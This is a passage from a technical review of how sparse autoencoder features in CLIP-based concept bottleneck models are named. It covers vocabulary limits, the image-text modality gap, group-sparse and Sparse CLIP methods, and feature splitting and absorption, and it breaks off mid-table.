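Removing words from the vocabulary made the names worse. Without "tree", the two features became "ornaments" and "branches", which may still be visible in the pictures. The bridge features became "prague" and "lisbon". Rao and colleagues note that Prague has a prominent arch bridge and Lisbon a prominent suspension bridge, which may explain why CLIP associates them. But someone who reads "lisbon" in the explanation for a photograph of San Francisco will think the model got the city wrong, when the feature has correctly detected a suspension bridge.

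*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a similar case in explaining individual neurons. One neuron seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but the labeled images used to explain it had no such label, and two explanation methods returned related concepts such as "trader name". The remedy was to add the missing concepts and run the method again. A bad suggestion does no harm because the user changes only the list of concepts, and the method discards any suggestion that fits the neuron's activations less well than the existing concepts do.

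Nearest-word naming has a weaker form of this protection. A new word replaces the old name only if its embedding is closer to the feature's dictionary vector. A larger vocabulary therefore can't lower a feature's alignment with its name, though the closer word may not describe the feature better.

Rao and colleagues chose the phrases to add after looking at the images. Their examples show that the lookup can pick a good phrase when the vocabulary contains one, and that it otherwise picks a misleading word without any warning. The examples don't show how many of the 8,192 features lack a good name among the 20,000 words. Measuring that would require a much larger vocabulary and a way to judge the names that changed.

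### The replication

Byrman and colleagues repeated the main experiments and published the results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They found that many active features appear misaligned with their names. This finding bears more directly on DN-CBM's explanations than the original survey does. Within each group, the survey was as likely to select a feature active on hardly any images as one active on thousands. An explanation lists features that are active on the image, so readers will see any wrong names those features have. Byrman and colleagues conclude that the explanations are unfaithful, meaning that the scores do not reflect the concepts the features are named after.

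The replication used less data than the original study. CC3M is a list of image links, and Byrman and colleagues note that only about 68% of them still worked in February 2025. Rao and colleagues had downloaded their copy in December 2023. If the replication used all the working links, it trained its SAE on roughly two million images instead of about three million. For Places365, it used one file in ten because of limited computing power.

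Both reductions could have made the names look worse. Rao and colleagues expect an SAE to learn better concepts from more images, and the top images for a feature are a little less typical when they are chosen from a tenth as many candidates. But the reductions probably don't explain the whole discrepancy, because the replication kept the original settings for ResNet-50 and two million images is still a large collection. The original paper also found poorly named features when it sampled the low-alignment group, so the two papers differ mainly in how much importance they give to bad names.

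### Pulling a feature toward its word

Byrman and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. After training the SAE in the usual way, they fine-tune it for 30 more epochs with an extra loss that pushes each dictionary vector toward the CLIP embedding of its word. Write $\mathcal{L}(a)$ for the SAE's original loss, $p_j$ for the dictionary vector of feature $j$ and $T(s_j)$ for the embedding of its name. Training then minimizes something of the form

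$$\mathcal{L}(a) + \mu \sum_j \left(1 - \cos\left(p_j, T(s_j)\right)\right)$$

where the coefficient μ sets how hard the extra term pushes. At μ = 1.0, the average cosine similarity between dictionary vectors and words comes out near 1. At μ = 0.0001, the value that worked best in their experiments, it is about 0.54, which corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees.

In the strong setting, every dictionary vector points almost exactly at a word, so two features with the same name have almost the same vector, and the decoder loses the difference between an arch bridge and a suspension bridge. The SAE then has to rebuild images from word embeddings, much as SpLiCE does, and it runs into the modality gap. The weak setting lets the vectors differ from their words.

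Moving the vector changes the feature to fit its name rather than correcting the name. Whether this helps depends on what the encoder does, because the encoder determines which images activate the feature.

Take the earlier example of a feature that is active on snowy landscapes but has the name "skiing", and suppose, with invented numbers in two dimensions, that "skiing" has the embedding (1, 0) and the feature's dictionary vector is (0.8, 0.6). A photograph of a skier has the embedding (0.9, 0.44) and an empty snowfield has (0.2, 0.98). If this feature had to rebuild each image alone, and we ignore the sparsity penalty, the best activation would be the dot product of the image with the dictionary vector:

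| | Dictionary vector (0.8, 0.6) | Dictionary vector moved to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with "skiing" | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Best activation for the skier | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Best activation for the empty snowfield | 0.75 | 0.20 |

After the move, the reconstruction loss favors an encoder that activates the feature much less on empty snow. If that activation falls, the score becomes more faithful to its name. But if the activations stay at 0.98 and 0.75, the explanations are as misleading as before, even though the alignment has improved.

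Researchers usually judge SAEs by the cosine similarity between dictionary vectors and known directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, argues that this confuses a claim about the decoder's geometry with a claim about the encoder's behavior. A rise in average similarity to 0.54 supports only the claim about geometry. After fine-tuning, it is weak evidence even of good naming, because the extra loss was designed to raise it.

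Byrman and colleagues have evidence besides the cosine from their own user study, in which the fine-tuned model's concepts were more interpretable than the original's, and the difference was statistically significant. The survey used images, so the improvement suggests that the encoder changed along with the decoder. The smaller dataset doesn't undermine this comparison, provided that both models had the same images. Accuracy fell slightly, as one would expect when the SAE is trained for a second goal besides reconstruction.

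The extra loss still has the same drawback as M-CBM's retraining, because the adjusted feature captures less of the snow and other features may not capture what it misses. Renaming the feature "snow" would have avoided this.

The extra loss also pulls a feature's vector toward its assigned word when the word is what's wrong. If "bridge" were missing from the vocabulary, training would pull a good bridge feature toward "prague". The method is safest for features whose names are already nearly right. For the rest, it would make sense to look for a better name first.

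### Naming with contrasting images

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, keep the features unchanged and try to choose better names for them. Their method, CSP, addresses the common mistake of naming a feature after something that merely tends to appear in the images that activate it most strongly. If those images mostly show cats sitting in cartons, a naming method may well call a carton feature "cat".

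CSP looks for images that can separate the two. For each of the 30 images that activate a feature most, it finds the most similar image, by CLIP embedding, that activates the feature less than average. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa. It then removes from the first embedding what the two have in common. With $a^+$ for the embedding of the activating image and $a^-$ for that of its partner, both of length 1, what remains is

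$$r = a^+ - \gamma\,(a^+ \cdot a^-)\,a^-$$

where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much to remove. The program combines the 30 results, giving more weight to images with stronger activations, and chooses the label whose CLIP embedding has the largest dot product with the total.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Let "carton" be (1, 0) and "cat" be (0, 1). A cat in a carton has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so by itself it is closer to "cat". Its partner, a cat without a carton, is (0, 1). With γ = 1,

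$$r = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.8 \times (0, 1) = (0.6, 0)$$

and the name is now "carton". With γ = 0.5 the result is (0.6, 0.4), which also gives "carton" but keeps part of the cat.

Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on two SAEs trained on activations inside CLIP's ViT-B/32, and on neurons from two ordinary image classifiers. One SAE, like DN-CBM's, used a sparsity penalty. The other, a TopK SAE, allowed only a fixed number of features to be active at once. From each network they took the 200 units with the highest average activation. They drew the labels from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.

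CSP was compared with three earlier methods: CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and Linear Explanations. SemanticLens averages the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a unit most and picks the closest label, so it resembles nearest-word naming with the average embedding in place of the dictionary vector. Linear Explanations fits a unit's activations over their whole range.

In the main test, an image generator draws pictures of the chosen label, and the score is how strongly they activate the feature, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. If the label is good, the pictures should activate the feature strongly. In the table, "extra labels" means that a vision-language model added its own suggestions to the label list after comparing activating images with contrasting ones.

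| Naming method | Penalty SAE | Penalty SAE, extra labels | TopK SAE | TopK SAE, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.96 | 30.78 | 50.36 | 53.64 |
| Linear Explanations | 29.16 | 31.40 | 53.68 | 56.81 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 33.37 | 33.26 | 53.21 | 57.78 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 34.73 | 35.33 | 57.21 | 62.03 |

Across all the networks and label lists, CSP scored 14.0% higher than SemanticLens, 10.6% higher than Linear Explanations and 6.0% higher than CLIP-Dissect. These are relative gains, so the differences in percentage points are smaller. With the original labels, the gains were statistically significant when Bouanani and colleagues pooled the units from all four networks. But on the penalty SAE, the kind most like DN-CBM's, CSP scored only 1.4 points higher than CLIP-Dissect, which is less than the standard error of either average.

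The choice of labels mattered about as much as the choice of method. Adding labels suggested from activating images alone raised scores by 8.0% on average, and using contrasting images as well increased the gain to 10.3%. This supports Rao and colleagues' suspicion that a limited vocabulary accounts for some bad names, with evidence from hundreds of units instead of a few chosen pairs.

CSP named one feature of the TopK SAE more accurately than the other methods did. Nearly all the feature's top images showed spiders, and the other methods gave it names such as "spider" and "garden spider", but generated pictures of these hardly activated it. CSP named it "spider web", and pictures of webs activated it strongly. The fifth-strongest of the top images showed a web with no spider in it. Someone glancing at the top images would probably have made the same mistake as the other methods, so surveys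 that show people only those images may be unreliable.

CSP can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar surroundings. With γ = 1, CSP subtracted most of what makes an elephant an animal and chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". The problem was worse for skin lesions, where all the images look alike and the activating and contrasting sets had an average similarity of 0.96. Full subtraction (γ = 1) then leaves a vector only 0.28 times as long as the original and removes much of the useful information. On these images, CSP with γ = 1 did worse than CLIP-Dissect, while γ = 0.5 did best once the label list included suggestions from contrasting images.

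A name that activates a feature strongly may still describe its ordinary behavior badly. Bouanani and colleagues measured how well activations on real photographs correlate with another vision-language model's score for the name. Averaged over the four networks, with the original labels, the correlation was 0.276 for Linear Explanations, 0.242 for CSP, 0.237 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.233 for SemanticLens. The other model's imperfect scores lower all these correlations, but even a well-chosen name is probably only a weak predictor of when a feature is active.

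None of these methods uses the dictionary vector, so the experiments don't measure how much CSP would improve on DN-CBM's lookup. Measuring this should be simple, since CSP needs only a feature's activations on a set of images and a list of labels.

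## Whether image features and word embeddings point in the same direction

DN-CBM's lookup compares a dictionary vector learned from images with word embeddings, even though CLIP places images and text in separate regions of its space. The lookup can still work because it only needs the right word to be closer than the other 19,999, and a gap that lowers every word's similarity equally doesn't change their ranking.

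### How the gap affects the ranking of words

Write $m$ for the average word embedding and $t_v$ for the difference between the embedding of word $v$ and that average, so that $T(v) = m + t_v$. CLIP scales text embeddings to length 1, so the similarity between a dictionary vector $p_j$ and the word is

$$\cos(p_j, T(v)) = \frac{p_j \cdot m + p_j \cdot t_v}{\lVert p_j \rVert}$$

The term $p_j \cdot m$ is the same for every word, so if the gap lies entirely in $m$, it shifts all the similarities equally and the feature keeps its name. But if some words lie further from the images than others, that difference is part of $t_v$ and can change the name.

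Here is an example with invented numbers. The first two coordinates describe content, and the third runs from the image region (negative) to the text region (positive). All vectors have length 1. A feature for violins has the dictionary vector (0.8, 0, −0.6), and two possible embeddings of "orchestra" compete with "violin":

| Word | Embedding | From content | From the gap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
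| "violin" | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.480 | −0.480 | 0.000 |
| "orchestra", same offset | (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | 0.288 | −0.480 | −0.192 |
| "orchestra", smaller offset | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.384 | −0.360 | 0.024 |

If both words have the same offset, each score drops by 0.48 and the feature is named "violin". If "orchestra" has the smaller offset, its score drops by only 0.36 and the feature is named "orchestra", although that word's content fits the feature less well.

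This can happen only because the dictionary vector has a component along the gap. With the vector (1, 0, 0), "violin" would score higher than either version of "orchestra". DN-CBM's dictionary vectors may have little component along the gap, because the SAE's decoder bias can absorb the average image embedding, so that the features describe differences from that average. The lookup makes no other correction, whereas SpLiCE subtracts the image and word averages and GRACE rotates the word embeddings.

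The example also shows that the right name can have a similarity of zero. Since $p_j \cdot m$ varies from feature to feature, low alignment may mean only that a dictionary vector points away from the text region. Higher alignment went with better names in the survey by Rao and colleagues, but a fixed alignment cutoff would probably hide some good names along with the bad ones.

Image and text embeddings differ by more than a constant offset. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on image and text embeddings from six models, including two versions of CLIP. When they shifted the embeddings so that the image and text averages matched, the two groups remained clearly separate. The groups nearly merged when the researchers removed the features that were active for only one kind of input. Some of these features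 responded to bad cropping in images, and others to patterns in names in text.

Dhimoïla and colleagues also prove that removing such modality-specific information leaves rankings unchanged if the visual and textual parts are orthogonal. If they aren't, words that carry different amounts of text-specific information can overtake one another in the ranking, as "orchestra" did. This might help explain why names like "kramer" and "ted" turn up in DN-CBM's explanations, but the experiments don't test it.

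### Split dictionaries

Features that cover both a thing and its name, such as violins and the word "violin", would avoid the problem. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* that training an SAE on both images and text rarely produces such features by itself. They trained SAEs for CLIP and three other models on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, and calculated the share of each feature's activation that came from images. Most shares were close to 0 or 1, and almost all the features responsible for most of the reconstruction were active for only one kind of input. Later papers call this a split dictionary.

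A feature can be active only for images even if its dictionary vector has almost no component along the gap. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each dictionary vector as a classifier to tell images from text, and many did little better than chance, especially for CLIP. They trace the difference in activation to the step in which the SAE sets weak activations to zero. Suppose a surfing feature needs a score of 0.3 to become active. A surfing photograph scores 0.4, while a caption about surfing scores 0.2 because text embeddings lie in a different region. The feature is not active for the caption, although its dictionary vector may point in a direction that both share.

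DN-CBM trains its SAE only on images, so the SAE can't develop text-only features and the measured split doesn't apply to it directly. The explanation for the split still mildly supports naming features by their nearest words, because a feature's dictionary vector can be comparable with words even if no text ever activates the feature. The most heavily used features weaken that support, since their vectors usually did separate images from text well.

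The image and text features in a split dictionary are still connected. Papadimitriou and colleagues score pairs of features by how often both are active on matching images and captions, multiplied by the similarity of their dictionary vectors. An image feature for surfboards had high scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions, so a single-word name would capture only part of what such an image feature corresponds to in text.

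### Group-sparse autoencoders

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, change the training so that images and captions share features. They first prove that a dictionary doesn't have to split into separate features for images and captions. If an image and its caption have a positive similarity, at least one dictionary vector used for the image must have a positive similarity with one used for the caption. Rewriting the second vector as a multiple of the first plus a remainder lets both codes use the same feature. This construction may need a new dictionary vector for every pair, so it is impractical for millions of pairs.

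Their group-sparse autoencoder adds a penalty on the activations $z^{\text{img}}$ of an image and $z^{\text{txt}}$ of its caption:

$$\sum_j \sqrt{\left(z_j^{\text{img}}\right)^2 + \left(z_j^{\text{txt}}\right)^2}$$

If the image activates one feature at 0.5 and the caption activates another at 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If both activate the same feature at 0.5, the penalty is √0.5, or about 0.71. During training, the full method also hides a random subset of features, the same ones for the image and the caption, before the SAE picks the 32 strongest. This pushes both to use the same remaining features and reduces the number of features that are never active.

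To measure the effect, Kaushik and colleagues classified images by comparing their SAE activations with those of the class names. This works only if images and words activate the same features. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 8,192 features:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary SAE | Group-sparse | Group-sparse with masking | CLIP embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.8 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 68.7 |
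| ImageNet | 30.3 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 68.6 |

The gains are substantial, but on ImageNet the best version still reaches little more than half of CLIP's accuracy. With training on COCO, the number of features active at least once for both images and text rose from 5,364 to 6,909. By this lenient standard, about 65% of the ordinary SAE's features were already shared. Papadimitriou and colleagues instead measured how much of a feature's activation comes from images and how much from text, which makes the split look more severe.

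Kaushik and colleagues also tested how this affects naming. They trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, named the features of both SAEs by nearest word, and listed the seven features whose dictionary vectors best matched the classifier. The ordinary SAE's list included "beautiful blonde" but also "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". The group-sparse SAE's list had "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "britney spears", and one odd name, "golden retriever". They conclude that nearest-word naming depends on shared features.

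The example fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because "polar bear" could be the correct name of a feature for pale fur. In that case, the ordinary SAE found less useful features but named them correctly. Checking this would require the images that activate each feature. Also, the ordinary SAE in this test learned from both images and captions, so its bad names may not be typical of DN-CBM.

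### One concept, two directions

It makes sense for images and text to share a feature only if a concept has roughly the same direction in both. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for CLIP and three similar models. For each model, they trained one SAE on the images in COCO and another on the captions. Each SAE had 8,192 features and allowed eight to be active at once.

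Features that stand for the same concept were found by measuring how strongly the activations of image and text features correlate across matching images and captions. Their dictionary vectors were then compared by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Pairs with higher correlations were closer together, but even at correlations of 0.8 and above, the distances clustered well above zero. For the concept "baseball" in CLIP, the image and text features had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, or an angle of about 55 degrees. For "policeman" the distance was 0.50, or 60 degrees. Larger versions of the models gave similar results.

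Some of this distance may come from the method, since a feature for baseball pictures and one for captions about swinging a bat would be active together without meaning quite the same thing. Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings also learn slightly different directions. But Papadimitriou and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.92 between the most heavily used features of repeated runs on another model, so randomness in training probably explains little of a drop to 0.58 for a common concept.

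Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions for images and text. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. Real images contain information that their captions leave out, which could produce a gap even if every shared concept had the same direction in both, so their measurements are better evidence than the proof.

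These results are more relevant to DN-CBM than the split dictionaries are, because one of the two SAEs learned from images alone. If a word's embedding lies near the text direction for its concept, DN-CBM's lookup has to find the word from an image direction about 55 degrees away, which is a cosine similarity of 0.58. That is still a strong match. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the word should score higher than most unrelated words.

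Related words are a greater danger. Suppose "baseball" has a similarity of 0.58 with the image feature, and "softball" has a similarity of 0.85 with "baseball". The similarity between "softball" and the feature could then be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.92, depending on how well "softball" matches the part of the image direction that "baseball" doesn't explain. Wrong names should therefore often be related to the right ones, like "lisbon" for a suspension bridge, and a larger vocabulary adds more wrong candidates as well as better names.

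Training a single shared feature makes the lookup easier at the expense of reconstruction. For one concept whose image direction φ and text direction ψ have similarity ρ, Lee and colleagues show that a moderately strong group-sparse penalty replaces both with the direction halfway between them:

$$p = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\lVert \phi + \psi \rVert}, \qquad \cos(p, \psi) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

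With ρ = 0.58, the similarity between the dictionary vector and the text direction rises to 0.89. But the feature now misses (1 − ρ)/2, or 21%, of the squared length of the image direction. When Lee and colleagues repeated the group-sparse method on ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy rose from 15.7% to 26.6%, while COCO reconstruction error rose from 0.090 to 0.105.

Lee and colleagues keep the two SAEs separate and pair their features afterwards, choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. This leaves every direction unchanged. Given a COCO image, the paired features ranked a correct caption first 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the group-sparse method, though the group-sparse method was slightly better at classifying ImageNet. DN-CBM could then name an image feature using the captions that activate its paired text feature, but it would need captions to do so,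 whereas its present lookup needs only a list of words.

Dhimoïla and colleagues find instead that shared features account for nearly all the alignment between images and text, using a weak penalty that encourages matching images and captions to have similar activations. Their interpretation is more favorable to nearest-word naming because it implies that many concepts have a common direction and that the gap lies mostly outside those directions. However, the penalty itself encourages shared features, and it didn't improve classification in the ViT-B/32 comparison by Lee and colleagues (13.0% with the penalty, 15.7% without). Under both interpretations, a concept's image direction could be partly shared with text and partly specific to images.

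### Sparse CLIP

Another option is to train CLIP itself so that its coordinates are interpretable. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) widen the final layer 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296 outputs, and add a ReLU so that no output is negative. Training still pulls matching images and texts together, with no SAE, decoder or reconstruction loss.

These changes give the coordinates a meaning that they lack in ordinary CLIP, whose loss stays the same when all the embeddings rotate together. In Sparse CLIP, most rotations would produce negative values, which the model doesn't allow. Two embeddings now have a high dot product only if the same coordinates are active in both, so training for similarity also encourages images and texts to share features.

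Qin and colleagues trained a large network on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In the sparser of two versions, an average of 0.47% of the coordinates are active, and most features are active for both images and text. This version averaged 75.1% accuracy on six classification benchmarks, the same as an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, but it was worse at matching photographs with captions. The images that activate a feature were also more alike than those for two published SAEs, with an average similarity of 0.559, compared with 0.521 and 0.519.

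To name a feature, Qin and colleagues run 98,619 words through the text network and see which ones activate it most. For features such as "dog" and "cat", the top words and the top images match well. Another feature is active for British banknotes, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities. Many geographical concepts have the same mismatch. If the feature were named after its top word, a photograph of British food would be labelled with the name of a city. Qin and colleagues report a close match for most features, but they illustrate this with examples and don't give an error rate for the names.

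Sparse CLIP is also a different model, so its features don't explain the CLIP networks already in use, and getting those features requires training from scratch. The wider layer adds 14% to the image network's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the good accuracy comes from the extra parameters or the sparsity.

### Naming by activation or by dictionary vector

A feature can be named after the words that activate it, or after the word whose embedding is most similar to its dictionary vector, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. In principle, activation is more relevant to a CBM because it is the concept score shown in the explanation.

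One could try this with DN-CBM by feeding word embeddings to its SAE. If $e_j$ is the encoder's weight vector for feature $j$, the two methods choose

$$\text{by dictionary vector: } \arg\max_v \; p_j \cdot T(v) \qquad\quad \text{by activation: } \arg\max_v \; e_j \cdot T(v)$$

provided that at least one word activates the feature. The biases drop out because they are the same for every word. So for a simple SAE, naming by activation is another nearest-word lookup, with the encoder's vector in place of the decoder's. It faces the same modality gap, and since the encoder has only learned from images, a feature may stay at zero for every word. Comparing the two names would still be a cheap check, since a large disagreement would suggest that the encoder and decoder don't match.

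Sparse CLIP avoids much of this problem because its training includes text. Even so, the texts that activate a feature don't always describe the images that activate it. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked at the coordinates of an ordinary CLIP network without an SAE. The texts that most activated one coordinate were about couples cuddling and hugging, while most of its top images contained a lot of red. Another was active for texts that express strong emotion, but its images had no clear pattern. Yan and colleagues class both as dominated by text. In an image classifier, naming either coordinate after its texts would be misleading.

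### Names that fit despite the gap

Rao and colleagues trained their SAE on images alone, made no special correction for the gap between image and text embeddings, and still got many names that fit, such as "sunglasses", "fog" and "striped". These examples are hand-picked, but a lookup among 20,000 words would almost never produce such matches if image directions had nothing to do with word embeddings.

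The vocabulary experiment is stronger evidence that image features and word embeddings point in similar directions, because it matched "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" each to the right feature. The directions the SAE learned from images were close enough to the text embeddings to distinguish two kinds of bridge, at least in this case.

Other features, such as one for badly cropped photographs, may have no good word. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which also names features by their similarity to words, reports just over 120 validated concepts and acknowledges that not all features correspond to simple concepts in its vocabulary. DN-CBM would still give such a feature the closest of its 20,000 words, and correcting for the modality gap would only change which word that is.

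## Whether sparse autoencoder features match human concepts

A feature can have an accurate name only if it stands for something people recognize, and nothing in an SAE's training ensures that. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with little total activation, which an SAE can often achieve with features that don't match human concepts. It may divide one concept among several features (splitting), leave gaps in a general feature where more specialized ones activate instead (absorption), or combine things that often occur together into one feature (merging).

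### Splitting, absorption and merging

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe splitting in a language model, where one feature was active on words starting with a capital L and another on those starting with a lowercase l. They don't consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to identify. DN-CBM's two features named "bridges" are a similar case. In a CBM, splitting can make a concept look less important than it is, because several features share its contribution to the class score. A user who wants to remove the concept also has to find all of them.

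Absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when one concept implies another, as "dalmatian" implies "dog". Suppose, in a simplified example, that the embedding of a dalmatian is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u$ for what all dogs share and $v$ for what is special about dalmatians. An SAE with one dictionary vector for each direction activates both features at 1, so the sum in the L1 penalty is 2. But the dalmatian feature could also have the dictionary vector $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

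$$u + v = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and this feature alone, at an activation of 1.41, rebuilds the image perfectly. The penalty is lower, and the "dog" feature stays at zero for every dalmatian.

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a small simulation with four true features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The simulation used an L1 coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the same as in DN-CBM, so a small coefficient does not rule out absorption. In a real language model, a feature for words starting with S was inactive on "short", and a feature for the word "short" carried information about its first letter instead. The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the number of features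 or the sparsity did not solve it.

An absorbed concept makes an explanation misleading by omission. A reader who sees "dalmatian" but no "dog" might conclude that the model didn't use the fact that the animal is a dog. A survey like the one for DN-CBM wouldn't reveal the gap, because the images that most activate "dog" would still all show dogs. Absorption may make the specific feature easier to name, since its dictionary vector contains everything that the word "dalmatian" implies. The nested SAE in *CFM* had the opposite problem, because the vectors of its fine features held only what those features added to their parents.

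In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for absorption in a setting close to DN-CBM's, with SAEs trained on whole-image CLIP embeddings of CC3M. They linked a specific feature to a general one if the general feature was usually active whenever the specific one was. With a TopK SAE, about a third of the features had such links. In these pairs, the general feature often activated more weakly than the specific one, and their activation strengths were poorly correlated. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption because a stronger specific feature tends to weaken the general one without switching it off.

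In a CBM, soft absorption could make "dog" contribute least to the class score when the breed is clearest. The experiment can't measure how common complete absorption is, because features that are rarely active together don't get linked. Some of the imbalance is reasonable, since a picture of an egg may be better evidence for "egg" than for "chicken". SAEs with nested groups of features reduced complete absorption but not soft absorption.

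SAEs merge concepts partly because they have too few features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two underlying concepts, one of which occurred only with the other. The loss was lowest when the feature mixed the two, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower loss than reconstructing only one perfectly. When the two concepts tended not to occur together, the feature included a negative amount of the second, and a stronger L1 penalty didn't help.

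CLIP's training on text can cause a different kind of merging. Grandien and colleagues found a general feature that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, apparently because English uses "pool" for both swimming and billiards. Nearest-word naming would probably call it "pool", which is arguably the best name, but someone who reads "pool" in the explanation for a picture of a bar will imagine water.

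### Matching features to human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured how well features match concepts that people have labeled. The concepts were the 312 attributes in the bird dataset CUB and the 80 object categories in COCO. They trained sparse autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on each dataset's image embeddings from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and from DINOv2, a vision network trained without text. No step involves naming a feature, so the test measures only how well the features match the labeled concepts.

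They treat a feature as present in an image if its activation is above zero. For one concept, let TP be the number of images that have both the label and the feature, FN the number with only the label, and FP the number with only the feature. The match is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{TP}}{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{TP} + \beta^2\,\text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

With β = 1 this is the F1 score, which counts missed images and false alarms equally. With β = 0.5, a missed image counts only a quarter as much as a false alarm.

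Because of splitting, the best single feature may cover only part of a concept, so Klotz and colleagues build a set of up to three features with a greedy procedure called fully-binary matching pursuit (FBMP). It selects the feature with the highest score, removes the labeled images that feature covers, and then selects the best feature for the rest. The set counts as active if any of its features is active. The procedure stops early if another feature would not raise the set's F1 score.

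In an invented example, the concept is "bridge" and there are twelve images. Images 1 to 3 show arch bridges, and images 4 to 6 show suspension bridges.

| Feature | Active on images | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 1–10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Arch bridges | 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Suspension cables | 4–7 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

If we take the single feature with the highest F1, we match "bridge" to rivers. FBMP with F0.5 starts with arch bridges. For the three bridges that remain, the cable feature scores 0.79 and the river feature 0.35, so it adds the cable feature. Together the two are active on images 1 to 7, with six correct images and one false alarm:

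$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 6}{2 \times 6 + 0 + 1} \approx 0.92$$

The procedure stops there because no bridges are left. Choosing by F1 at each step would have started with rivers, which cover every bridge, and stopped at 0.75. This shows why it helps to favor features with few false alarms.

In the real data, sets of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did, so splitting is common enough to matter. Simply taking the features with the best individual scores doesn't work. For a nested SAE with 2,048 features on COCO, a set of ten chosen that way had an adjusted F1 score of 0.16, compared with 0.40 for FBMP. (The adjustment subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, since a larger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match.)

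FBMP can repair only some kinds of splitting. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" divided into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A set that is active when *either* feature is active would also be active for birds with striped wings or plain bellies. The concept requires both features to be active at once, and FBMP can't express that condition.

### Changing one attribute at a time

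A feature can match a label without responding to what the label describes. For example, a feature that responds to one species of bird will match "spotted breast" fairly well if that species has a spotted breast. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs, for example by adding spots to a bird's plain breast while keeping its pose and background. In COCO scenes they only removed objects, because an added car or table would often look out of place. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

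For each pair, they check whether the matched set of features switches on (+1), switches off (−1) or stays the same (0). Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ for the attributes they added and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for those they removed. The final score, the TAPAScore, is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

A perfect set of features would score 2 on the birds, where each edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 on the scenes.

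In a blind recheck of edited bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, the reviewers rejected about 11%. Features matched to attributes that the edits were not meant to change also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but if changing one part of a bird affects a fifth of the other concepts, an explanation could change in several unrelated places.

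Klotz and colleagues also applied their measures to an untrained SAE and to random activations, where no concepts should appear. The TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero and the matching score fell clearly. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, was nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs. Another measure, of how well the SAE keeps similar images close together, was even higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the monosemanticity score was designed for single features, whereas they averaged it over a whole SAE. Still, a high average is poor evidence that an SAE has found human concepts.

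### More features, better matches and weaker responses

The SAEs in these tests differ in how they limit activity. A TopK SAE allows 32 features per image, and a BatchTopK SAE allows an average of 32 across a batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and a Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups. With CLIP, the number of features affected them as follows:

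| SAE | Best match with bird labels | Response to bird edits | Response to object removal in scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
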